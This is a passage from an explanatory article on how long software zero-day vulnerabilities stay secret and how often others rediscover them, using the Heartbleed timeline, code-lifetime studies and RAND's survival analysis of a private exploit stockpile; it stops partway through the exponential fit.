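# How long secret software vulnerabilities last and how often others find them

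## What a zero-day is and the two questions asked about it

A zero-day is a software flaw that someone can attack and that has no public fix. The name refers to the zero days defenders have had to prepare. Criminals, armies and intelligence agencies use zero-days to break into computers, and security firms use them to test defences. A zero-day's value depends mostly on how few people know about it, so two questions keep coming up. How long does the flaw stay secret? And how likely is it that somebody else has already found it?

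A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. The flaw need not be a coding mistake. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of the Love Letter virus of 2000, which relied on Windows hiding the last part of a file's name, so that the program LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs looked like a harmless text file. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software) removes the flaw by releasing changed code, called a patch. A public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures gives the flaw a CVE number so that people know they are discussing the same one.

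Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed usually goes through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, both keep quiet for an agreed period (the embargo), and the news and the patch come out together. Finders often set a deadline. In 2014, Google's policy was to give vendors 60 days for a critical flaw, or seven if attackers were already using it. Many vendors also run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

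Definitions of "zero-day" vary. Herr and colleagues describe zero-days as flaws that attackers use before the vendor learns of them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines them as flaws with no public fix, in an abstract that Forno (2017) forwarded to a security mailing list. RAND's definition is broader because it includes flaws that the vendor knows about and is repairing, as well as flaws that nobody has ever attacked. It suits questions about secrecy better, since a flaw can stay secret for years without anyone using it.

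### Three durations on one timeline

A software flaw begins when a programmer writes it into the code. Once the vendor releases that code, everyone who runs it is exposed, though nobody knows it yet. Later, someone finds the flaw and tells few people or none. Someone else may find it too. Eventually someone reports it to the vendor or an attack reveals it, the vendor publishes a patch, and users install the patch over the following days, months or years.

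Three durations can be measured on that timeline. The code lifetime runs from the release of the flawed code to its fix. The secret lifetime runs from the first private discovery to the day the flaw becomes publicly known. The rediscovery lag runs from the first report to the next independent report. When a bug is called "two years old" in a news story, that age is nearly always the code lifetime, but readers can easily think somebody secretly held the flaw as a weapon for two years.

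They also differ in how easy they are to measure. Release dates are listed in public version histories, and reports are timestamped. But the first private discovery often leaves no record outside the finder's own files, and a finder who plans to attack has good reason to keep those secret. So the secret lifetime, which matters most to anyone worried about attackers, is also the hardest to measure.

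### Heartbleed

The best-known case of two parties finding the same flaw is Heartbleed. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of web servers use for encrypted connections. Version 1.0.1 added a "heartbeat", in which one computer sends a short message along with its length, and the other sends the message back to show that it is still connected. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), the receiving program did not check the stated length against the message it received. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back those bytes plus nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to them in the other computer's memory. That could include passwords or the server's private encryption key. The patch discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds that of the message received.

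*The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) recounts that a German graduate student, one of OpenSSL's unpaid volunteers, made the mistake that caused Heartbleed, and a British consultant approved the change. OpenSSL added the code on 31 December 2011 and released it to users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Nobody reported the bug for two years. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that when it became public, between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

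Neel Mehta of Google's security team then found Heartbleed, though Google would not give the exact day. Its logs show a patch on 21 March 2014, and Google sources said he found the bug no earlier than 1 March, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*. Google patched its own servers, told some infrastructure companies under embargo, and notified OpenSSL on 1 April.

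Two days later, Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the same flaw while trying out new safety checks in its testing tools. Eronen (2014), who worked at Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI), wrote to a security mailing list that this happened at about 09:30 Finnish time on 3 April. In California it was still 2 April, which probably explains why some timelines give the earlier date. Codenomicon reported the flaw to NCSC-FI that afternoon. Eronen's colleague Sovanto (2014) writes in *Heartbleed* that the two of them had reproduced the leak by about 22:15 that night, were getting login details out at 23:42, and had the private key at 02:45.

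One of Sovanto's open questions from those first hours was "Is this vulnerability already known by someone?" To find out, Codenomicon ran decoy servers, or honeypots, from 4 April. They logged any attempt to use the flaw on a network of 2,000 to 3,000 internet addresses, mostly in Finland. The first hits came at around 23:00 on 7 April, about two hours after the flaw became public.

The flaw became public that evening because a second group had found it. At 18:19 Finnish time, NCSC-FI sent OpenSSL a detailed report and proposed a coordinated release. OpenSSL already had Google's report and had begun to suspect that someone was leaking the flaw to outsiders. It judged that waiting had become too risky and published at around 21:00 without telling the Finns, who heard about it when someone at Codenomicon phoned Eronen. That morning, Red Hat, which makes a version of the Linux operating system,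 had given other Linux makers a planned publication date of 9 April, according to a timeline that Danen (2014) of Red Hat annotated on the mailing list.

In the hurry, NCSC-FI asked for a CVE number without giving any details, so the flaw ended up with two numbers. Codenomicon's page *The Heartbleed Bug* lists one of them as a duplicate. OpenSSL (2014) thanked only Mehta for the discovery in its advisory, so anyone counting finders from the advisory would count only one.

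Publication did not end the danger either. Heartbleed stopped being a zero-day on 7 April, and all but five of the 100 most popular sites had patched within a day. But Durumeric and colleagues found that patching levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after publication 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

| Duration | From | To | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
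| Code lifetime | Release of version 1.0.1, 14 March 2012 | Patch, 7 April 2014 | 754 days |
| Secret lifetime | Mehta's find, between 1 and 21 March 2014 | Publication, 7 April 2014 | 17 to 37 days, if Mehta was the first to find it |
| Rediscovery lag | Google's report, 1 April 2014 | Codenomicon's report to NCSC-FI on 3 April, or NCSC-FI's to OpenSSL on 7 April | 2 or 6 days |

Even specialists mix these up. Herr and colleagues write that the flaw lay dormant for three years and that two parties then discovered it within a few days of each other. According to the dated record, it lay dormant for a little over two years, and the two discoveries were at least 13 days apart. The reports were a few days apart.

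The same confusion turns up in the argument over Google's conduct. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told the Illawarra Mercury that Google should have gone to OpenSSL at once. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought the delay reasonable because the bug had been there for two years, so 11 more days could hardly have made much difference. That holds only if the risk was about the same on every day of those two years, and it probably wasn't. Sovanto attributes the double discovery to recent flaws in other encryption software (Apple's and GnuTLS's), which had drawn researchers towards similar code. If attackers' attention shifted the same way, a day in late March 2014 was much more dangerous than a day in 2012.

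### How far one case goes

Heartbleed shows that independent rediscovery happens, even to a flaw in code that thousands of companies had relied on without examining. The two discoveries came close enough together to change what a vendor did within three hours. But we can't calculate a rate of rediscovery from this one case. We would need to know how many comparable flaws people found around that time and how many of those only one person found, and having a single finder doesn't make a flaw newsworthy.

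Any recorded gap between the first and second finds of Heartbleed was bound to be short, whatever the odds of a second find over a year or ten, because nobody has a reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out. A second find could only enter the record between Mehta's discovery and the patch, a span of 17 to 37 days. If Codenomicon had switched on its new checks a week later, the patch would have come first, even with the planned release date of 9 April, and Heartbleed would have been recorded as a flaw with one finder.

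The case also depends on the two finds being independent, and by 3 April word of the flaw was already spreading. CloudFlare, which runs network services for other websites, had patched it on 31 March. Eronen states that Codenomicon found the bug on its own, and there is no good reason to doubt this, since the firm found it while testing its own tools and reported it to the authorities within about five hours. On the evening of 7 April, though, OpenSSL could not tell whether Codenomicon had found the bug independently or learned of it through a leak.

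### Who needs the answers

Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk on RAND's research, divides the subject slightly differently, into three questions. She asks whether others know of a given zero-day, how long it will stay undiscovered and undisclosed, and what percentage of vulnerabilities other people independently discover and disclose in a given time. Someone holding a zero-day would most like an answer to the first question, but there is usually no way to answer it directly for a particular flaw. The other two can be estimated from past flaws, so research has focused on them.

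Governments have the most obvious use for the estimates. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can keep it for spying or tell the vendor, and American agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Ablon lists defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with partner countries as interests that affect the decision. It also depends largely on whether an adversary has the same flaw. If the adversary does, telling the vendor protects the government's own citizens. If not, publishing the flaw lets the adversary defend itself while it keeps a private reserve of other flaws. *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, an article in the trade magazine Technology Decisions, reports this last argument from the RAND work.

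Herr and colleagues suggest that vendors should fix flaws with a short rediscovery lag faster and could take more time over the rest. A bug bounty does the most good when it removes a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found. If independent searchers almost never find the same flaw, paying for one takes little away from attackers. Rediscovery also matters to buyers and sellers on the private market, because a flaw that others keep finding loses its value sooner.

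The two best-known estimates of how often others find the same vulnerability measure different things. One is about 5.7% a year, for a private stockpile that RAND studied, and the other is 12.7%, for bug reports that Herr and colleagues collected.

### Another researcher, or an attacker

Neither figure measures the chance that an attacker has the flaw. On 7 April, according to the Illawarra Mercury, the second report made OpenSSL fear that hackers had the flaw too. Acting on that fear was sensible under pressure, but a second researcher finding a flaw is much weaker evidence that attackers have it than an attacker being found with it.

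Researchers count vulnerabilities that people have reported, and Herr and colleagues acknowledge that their data use disclosure as a stand-in for discovery. Attackers don't file reports, so a duplicate in a vendor's tracker shows that two parties willing to talk to the vendor found the same bug, but not whether attackers search in the same places. A party may also know about a flaw without having an exploit for it. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence service may have the skill to combine several minor flaws into a working exploit, while a less capable group has to wait for a flaw it can use immediately.

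The inference fails in the other direction too. An attacker can learn of a flaw without finding it, by buying it or through a leak. Gray said that groups which get advance notice of such problems "always leak like sieves". Someone may also still have a flaw in their arsenal even if no second researcher ever reports it. Virus Bulletin's *A week of Heartbleed* (2014) noted that late public disclosure doesn't mean nobody had found the bug earlier.

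It is still unclear whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before April 2014. Two anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for about two years. American intelligence officials denied it, and *More on Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) found no word games in their statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published information suggesting that at least one attacker may have used the flaw from November 2013. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored network traffic from three research institutions and a honeypot, and found no attacks before disclosure. They call this strong evidence against widespread scanning in the periods covered. But the records have large gaps. Those that go back furthest, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cover two months of 2012 and two months of 2013, then nothing until late January 2014.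 A quiet attack on a few chosen servers in the summer of 2013 would not appear in any of the records, and according to Sovanto such an attack leaves no trace on the server it hits.

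## How long flaws sit in code and how long attacks with them go unnoticed

Heartbleed's code lifetime is easy to calculate because people searched OpenSSL's history and found the change that caused it. Nobody does that for most flaws, so researchers who want an average over thousands of them need a method. Open-source projects keep their code in version control software, usually Git, which stores every change as a "commit" along with its author, its date and the lines it altered. The fix for a flaw is itself a commit, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database often links to it. The date of that commit marks the end of the flaw's lifetime. The start is harder to find because programmers who introduce a vulnerability don't know they have done so.

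### Tracing a fix back to the mistake

The careful way to measure how long a flaw has sat in code is to read old versions. Ozment and Schechter did this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) for 140 flaws found over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They searched earlier versions by hand for the first release that contained each flaw, and when in doubt they took the earliest possible date. This work is too slow to do for thousands of flaws.

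Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, automated the search for the commit that introduced each flaw. They used Git's "blame" command, which lists the last commit to change each line of a file, on every line that a fix deleted or altered. A fix usually changes the faulty lines, so the last commit to change them may have introduced the flaw. The command often returns several commits, and Li and Paxson used the most recent, so their figures are minimum ages.

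The tracing can still go wrong. If someone later changed a faulty line for an unrelated reason, the flaw looks newer than it is. Li and Paxson got life spans under ten days for 6.5% of their flaws, and when they checked by hand, the flaws turned out to be older. The command can't trace fixes that only add lines, such as a missing check, so they left out these fixes, which made up 22.8% of the total. A fix may also not touch the faulty code at all, though they found this in only one of 25 fixes they sampled.

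Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured this error on 1,171 flaws from the Linux kernel, the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. Experts had already identified the commit that introduced each flaw. Li and Paxson's rule underestimated the flaws' lifetimes by 347 days on average, and the true mean was 1,248 days. The researchers also tested VCCFinder, an earlier tool that tries to identify the commit itself by picking the one "blame" returns most often. They measured its accuracy at about 40%, while its makers had reported 96% after checking a sample by hand.

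Their own method gives up on the guilty commit and estimates only a date. It runs "blame" on the lines that the fix removed and on the lines next to code that it added, then averages the dates of all the commits that come up:

$$d_h = \frac{\sum_i b_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

$d_i$ is the date of commit $i$, and $b_i$ is the number of times "blame" returned it. Suppose three lines trace back to a commit from 2010 and one line to a commit from 2014. Li and Paxson's rule would date the flaw to 2014, while the weighted average would give 2011.

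On the known cases, this method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days. Its errors on single flaws had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so it is useless for dating any particular bug. It is more accurate for averages, with a margin of error that Alexopoulos and colleagues calculate as 395 days for a group of 20 flaws and 176 days for 100. But those margins assume that the method's errors average out to zero, and on the known cases they didn't. The estimates averaged 163 days too long for Linux and 38 days too short for Chromium, and collecting more flaws doesn't remove this kind of error. The test set also leaves out kernel flaws that predate the kernel's move to Git, so the method is untested on the oldest ones.

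Researchers also have to decide when a flaw's lifetime starts and ends. One CVE number for Linux's Bluetooth drivers covers five faulty commits spread over eight years. Another covers a bug introduced in 2015, which a cleanup accidentally removed about a year later and another change brought back. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first faulty commit to the last fixing one, which gives both flaws the longest possible lifetime.

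### Four measurements of code lifetime

Of the 140 OpenBSD flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied, 87 (62%) were already in their baseline, version 2.3, released in May 1998. It took 961 days, or 2.6 years, for people to report half of those 87. That is a lower bound on the median time to report an original flaw, because more of them were presumably still undiscovered when the study ended. The 961 days also leave out any time a flaw existed before version 2.3, and some of the code was older than that.

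Li and Paxson covered far more software, with 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects. In half of the projects, the median flaw had lasted more than 438 days. A third of all the flaws had lasted more than three years, and the oldest was over 21 years old when the developers of the Kerberos login system fixed it in January 2016.

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied fewer projects more closely. They linked 5,914 flaws in 11 projects to their fixes and could date 5,436 of them, with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078. The mean varied widely by project, at 758 days for Chromium, 1,339 for Firefox, 1,733 for the Linux kernel and 2,602 for OpenSSL. Heartbleed, the most famous flaw in OpenSSL, lasted 828 days counted from the commit rather than the release, less than a third of the project's mean.

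RAND made the fourth measurement to advise the US Marine Corps on what it would cost to keep a supply of working cyber weapons, which depends on how soon vendors patch the flaws that the weapons use. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues define a life span as the time from a flaw's introduction until a system running the software has the patch. They measure only part of it, called operational time, which ends when the vendor releases the patch. Because they usually don't know when the flaw entered the code, they count from the last major software update before the flaw was discovered.

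The 233 flaws in Tierney and colleagues' data, mostly zero-days that attackers had used, fall into nine product categories. Enterprise IT infrastructure, such as routers and mail servers, has the longest average, at 1,115 days. That category contains only ten flaws, which range from 12 to 3,011 days, with a median of 510. Four of the ten were in Microsoft's Exchange mail server and lasted so long that Tierney and colleagues leave them out of one chart to keep the rest readable. Home routers and similar equipment average 1,078 days across eight flaws, and desktop software averages 126 days across 98 flaws.

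The starting point probably explains much of that gap. If a vendor issues major updates every few weeks, the last one before discovery is always recent, however old the flaw is. The longest operational time for any desktop program in the RAND data, browsers included, is 650 days, less than the average age that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for flaws in Chromium. So the RAND figures don't measure how long flaws sit in browsers. They may be more useful to the Marine Corps, because an update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw.

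| Study | Flaws | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | 87 original flaws in OpenBSD | Release of version 2.3 | Report or first repair | Median at least 961 days |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 in 682 projects | Latest earlier change to the repaired lines | Fix | Median over 438 days in half the projects |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 in 11 projects | Estimated date of the faulty commit | Last fixing commit | Mean 1,501 days, median 1,078 |
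| Tierney and colleagues | 233, mostly exploited zero-days | Last major update before discovery | Patch release | Means of 73 to 1,115 days by category |

The studies also disagree about whether some kinds of flaw last longer than others. Li and Paxson found a median of 230 days for SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands through a web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its memory. They report that balancing the data across projects made no difference. Alexopoulos and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their pooled data, but it disappeared when they looked within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone. They attribute the pattern to differences between projects, each of which has its own mix of flaws. This explanation seems better supported, at least for large C and C++ projects, but their sample includes little of the web software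 in which Li and Paxson found the shortest-lived flaws.

### Whether code gets safer with age

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned the assumption that finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers. If it did, the rate at which people find flaws in a given version of a program should fall over the years. He couldn't rule out that the rate was constant. He found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, and he noted other possible reasons for the drop in the fourth, Red Hat Linux 6.2.

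Ozment and Schechter wrote partly to answer Rescorla. They objected that the database he used often failed to mention that older versions of a program also had a flaw, which makes flaws look younger than they are. They dated flaws in OpenBSD from the code itself and found that reports of the original flaws declined, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. One of the seven statistical models they tried fitted acceptably. According to that model, the expected rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, leaving roughly 42 in the code after seven and a half years.

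They admit that the number of reports depends on how many people are looking and how good they are, which nobody records. A fall in reports could mean that flaws are running out or that researchers have moved on to newer software. The result also doesn't carry over easily to other systems, such as Windows. They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared so much about security that if reports hadn't declined there, they presumably wouldn't decline anywhere. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

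Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped flaws by the year they were fixed and found that the average age at fixing rose by about 43 days a year. The distribution of ages stretched but kept its shape. If the rise came from developers introducing fewer new flaws, old flaws would make up a growing share and the shape would change. The authors therefore think it more likely that programmers add flaws about as fast as others remove them while the code as a whole gets older. Fixed flaws are on average younger than the surrounding code, and in Chromium the difference has grown. The authors see this as a good sign, because it could mean that the oldest parts are nearly free of flaws. It could also mean that few people search those parts, though they doubt this.

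These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ozment and Schechter found that flaws dwindled in one fixed body of code, while Alexopoulos and colleagues studied whole projects, to which programmers kept adding. Old code can slowly get safer while new code keeps the program as a whole from doing so.

### Why an old flaw may be easy to find

It is tempting to think that a flaw which has survived for ten years must be well hidden, and that whoever holds it can count on keeping it. The shape of the lifetimes is one reason for doubt. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that they follow an exponential distribution closely up to about 5,000 days:

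$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1501}\,e^{-x/1501}$$

where $x$ is the lifetime in days. An exponential distribution is what we would get if every flaw had the same chance of being fixed on any given day, regardless of its age. With a mean of 1,501 days that chance is about 22% a year. About 9% of flaws would then last ten years or more by luck alone, without being any harder to find than the rest. This doesn't prove that all flaws are equally easy, since the data mix projects with very different averages and contain no flaw that is still undiscovered. But great age among known flaws needs no special explanation. Li and Paxson also found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity and its life span, which suggests that even dangerous flaws can wait a long time for someone to notice them.

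Some old flaws also come to light soon after somebody tries a new tool. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Of the five longest-lived flaws in the known cases that Alexopoulos and colleagues used, four were in the Linux kernel, each about 5,000 days (over 13 years) old. Two of those were in the drivers for USB devices, and for most of that time nobody had run the right test on those drivers. A fuzzer called syzkaller found both. The researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, when he resumed the project. Other researchers then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found more flaws in kernel versions that people had already fuzzed extensively.

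Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of memory flaws in Linux neither jumped when fuzzers came into wide use around 2016 nor dropped afterward, as it should have if fuzzers simply cleared out old flaws. One reason may be that new fuzzing methods keep arriving, so old flaws are never fully cleared out. Another may be that most of the 3,000 or more Linux bugs that developers have fixed thanks to syzkaller never got a CVE number, so they don't appear in the data.

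Language models are the latest such tool. When one finds a bug that has been in a program for decades, the bug's age shows only that earlier searchers missed it, perhaps because they used other methods or never opened that file. Its age is no reason to expect that the next person to run the same model on the same code will miss it too, and when many people search with similar models, they do report duplicates. Someone keeping a flaw secret therefore cares less about its age than about how others will search for it next.

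### Dating attacks from download records

None of the code studies shows when attackers found a flaw, but attackers' files are sometimes recorded. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used two collections of data that the antivirus company Symantec had gathered from its customers' computers. One recorded every time the antivirus program caught a known threat. The other recorded every executable file, harmless or not, that consenting customers had downloaded since February 2008, and when they downloaded it. This second collection held 32 billion reports on about 300 million files from 11 million computers.

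The download log made the method possible because it included files that nobody recognised as malicious at the time. Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly known flaws in Windows software and looked up which named viruses exploited them. They took the digital fingerprint of every file caught under those names from the antivirus records, then searched the download log for the same fingerprints. The earliest download is the start of the attack, as far as the log can show. If it came before the flaw was publicly disclosed, the attack was a zero-day attack, and its duration is the time between the two dates.

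"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with a reported average of 312 days and a median of eight months. The dates the paper lists for each flaw give an average of about 360 days and a median of about nine months, so the published figures are best read as "most of a year". Fifteen of the 18 attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of two to 100,000.

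An attack's duration is a minimum for how long the flaw was secret, since someone had to find the flaw and write the exploit before the attack began. RAND's 6.9-year average for a private stockpile is counted from discovery, which is one reason it is so much longer. Bilge and Dumitras also call their durations lower bounds, particularly for the earliest attacks. Their log begins in February 2008, and the two earliest attacks begin the same month. One of them, the 30-month case, used the Windows shortcut flaw that the Stuxnet worm later made famous, and it may well have started before the log did.

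The eight flaws disclosed in 2009 had been under attack for an average of 227 days, and the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011 for an average of 544 days. The increase may reflect the length of the record, since the researchers could look back three years for a flaw disclosed in 2011 but only about one year for one disclosed in early 2009. Attackers may also have become better at hiding.

The method may also make some attacks look older than they were, because it links a file to a flaw through the name of the virus. If early versions of a worm spread without the exploit and only later versions included it, the method could still count the early files as attacks on the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras reduced this risk by discarding generic virus names, but it remains for the flaws they tie to several worm families.

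The larger problem is that the method misses some attacks. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had listed for the same period. Attacks through websites don't show up in antivirus records of files. Some malware changes its files from copy to copy, so the fingerprints don't match. Many exploits hide in PDF or Word files, which the download log ignored. An attack that nobody ever caught has no virus name or fingerprint, so it can't enter the sample at all. A careful attacker who goes after ten people is more likely to stay unseen than a worm that hits a million computers, and probably keeps the flaw for longer. The average is therefore likely too short, though nobody can say by how much.

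### Counting the zero-days that attackers use

Google's threat researchers publish a yearly count of zero-days that attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023, the highest count so far. Google counts a flaw if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was publicly available. Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks only up to public disclosure, so Google's count also includes flaws that were public but not yet fixed.

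In May 2025, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gave Google's counts of exploited zero-days as 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023. By March 2026, those counts had risen to 78 and 100. Charrier and colleagues say their numbers may shift as people discover past incidents, so the 2025 figure will probably rise too, and comparisons with earlier years slightly understate it.

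Larger gaps in the counts don't close within a year or two. Charrier and colleagues count 14 zero-days in "edge devices", such as routers and security appliances at the border of a company's network, and say the true number is probably higher. Most such devices can't run the monitoring software that catches intruders on ordinary computers, which is why Chinese state-linked groups concentrate on them. The count is therefore least complete for some of the equipment that well-funded attackers prefer.

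The number of flaws used also differs from the number of attacks. Several break-ins to phones in 2025 used chains of three or more flaws, each counted separately. One flaw can also serve several attackers. In mid-July 2025 a Russian criminal group used a zero-day, CVE-2025-8088, that at least one other group was using in the same period. The groups may not have found it separately, since exploits change hands. Charrier and colleagues note that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits with one another.

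A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser makers' defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding their activity. They would need to know how many browser attacks went unnoticed to tell how much each explains the fall.

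## The RAND study of a private stockpile

To avoid the gaps in counts of zero-day attacks, Ablon and her co-author Andy Bogart used records from a private group that finds flaws, writes exploits for them and keeps both secret. They obtained the records through a research contact and checked how many of the flaws had since become public.

Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers have worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so they treat its stockpile as a rough stand-in for what a capable state might hold. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, for products from 64 vendors. Of these exploits, 55 target Microsoft products and 39 target Linux. Another 20 to 30 exploits from the later years are missing because they were too sensitive to share.

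Ablon and Bogart list 21 researchers who wrote 204 exploits, and three of the 21 wrote 92. One wrote 41, all for Linux. The data therefore partly reflect a few people's habits and talents. Ablon and Bogart calculate their margins of error as if the exploits were independent, so the margins are probably too narrow.

### Dating discovery and exposure

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation. For each exploit, they looked for what Ablon and Bogart call its birth, the day when someone at BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth an exploit. Most of these dates came from the logs of BUSBY's code storage system, and a few from a developer's memory. The study is unusual in having these dates, but they record only BUSBY's own discovery, and someone else may have found a flaw earlier and kept it secret.

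A flaw counted as dead from the day someone outside BUSBY made it public. To find that day, each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for function names and other identifying details. The analysts counted a flaw as dead even if the public description treated it as an ordinary error. Running the exploit against the latest version of the program would have been a surer check, but they seldom had permission.

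Many flaws turned out to be neither simply alive nor simply dead, so Ablon and Bogart sorted them into seven categories:

| Category | Exploits | What happened to the flaw | Role in the survival analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | Still secret, in a product the vendor maintains | Still secret |
| Immortal | 13 | Still secret, in a product the vendor no longer updates | Left out |
| Security patch | 69 | An outsider found it, and an advisory or patch followed | Death |
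| Publicly shared | 6 | An outsider described it without any security advisory | Death |
| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY published it | Left out |
| Code refactor | 21 | The vendor rewrote the code and removed it, apparently without noticing it | Left out |
| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts could not tell | Left out |

A flaw may be immortal only because the vendor abandoned the product soon after BUSBY found the flaw, so immortal flaws aren't necessarily hard to find. BUSBY killed some of its own flaws because it expected other people to find them soon, and some because it wanted to use them in teaching or marketing. Flaws that a vendor removed by rewriting the code can still be exploited in older versions, so Ablon and Bogart compare them to zombies. A flaw can be dead in one product and alive in another. Microsoft patched a flaw that let attackers break out of a restricted environment in one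 of its products, but nobody had found the same flaw in another company's product that reused the code.

The often-quoted figure that 40% of BUSBY's 207 flaws became public includes eight that BUSBY published itself, along with 69 that were patched and six that were shared publicly. Outsiders exposed the other 75, or 36% of the total.

Exploit developers at other groups told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because vendors change the code, and fewer because another researcher finds the flaw. In BUSBY's records, outside discovery was the more common cause. Even if vendors had removed all 24 uncertain flaws by rewriting code, rewriting would account for 45 losses and outside discovery for 75. The developers may also be counting exploits that an update broke without removing the flaw.

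### Censored records and the survival curve

To estimate the average secret lifetime, Ablon and Bogart had to account for flaws that were still secret when their data ended on 1 March 2016, which statisticians call censored records. If BUSBY found a flaw in early 2011 and it was still secret in March 2016, it had lasted at least five years, but its full lifetime was unknown. Leaving these records out would discard many of the longest-lived flaws. Treating March 2016 as the end of their secrecy would underestimate their lifetimes.

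Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they commonly solve it with a method called Kaplan–Meier estimation. It lines the flaws up by age instead of by calendar date. Whenever a flaw dies, the estimated chance of surviving to that age drops by the share of the flaws still under observation that died:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

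Here $t_i$ is an age at which at least one flaw died, $d_i$ is the number that died at that age, and $n_i$ is the number still secret and under observation just before that age.

Suppose a stockpile holds five flaws. Outsiders find three of them, after one, three and eight years. The other two are still secret when the data end, at ages two and five.

| Age in years | Event | Flaws under observation | Survival |
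|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders find a flaw | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | Data end, flaw still secret | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Outsiders find a flaw | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 5 | Data end, flaw still secret | 2 | 0.53 |
| 8 | Outsiders find a flaw | 1 | 0.53 × 0 = 0 |

The flaw that leaves the data at year two doesn't lower the curve, but it makes the next drop larger. It counts as a survivor at year one and is no longer counted at year three, so the death that year is one in three rather than one in four. The last death takes the curve from 0.53 to zero because only one flaw was left. Real curves are also fragile at the right-hand end, where few flaws remain and each death lowers the curve a lot.

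The average of the three known lifetimes is four years. The average lifetime estimated from the curve is the area under it, 1 × 1 + 0.80 × 2 + 0.53 × 5, or about 5.3 years. This average is higher because it also accounts for the two flaws that were still secret. The method assumes that censored flaws would have died at the same rate as other flaws of their age.

Ablon and Bogart could use the 127 exploits that had a known birth date and were either still secret (64) or exposed by outsiders (63). According to the curve, a quarter of exploits are exposed within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years. Averaging only the 63 exposed exploits would have given a lifetime of about 2.3 years, judging by the number exposed in each year of age.

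The survival curve becomes much less reliable with age because it rests on fewer exploits. The first year's estimate uses all 127, but the eighth year's uses only 17 and the tenth year's only three. Estimated survival was 33% after nine years, and one death in the tenth year cut it to 20%. The 9.53-year quartile therefore depends on one exploit. The 95% confidence interval for survival at ten years runs from 4% to 44%.

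### The exponential fit behind the 6.9 years

An average requires the whole curve, and BUSBY's curve never reaches zero because some old flaws were still secret. Ablon and Bogart filled in the rest with an exponential curve, the shape that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for code lifetimes:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

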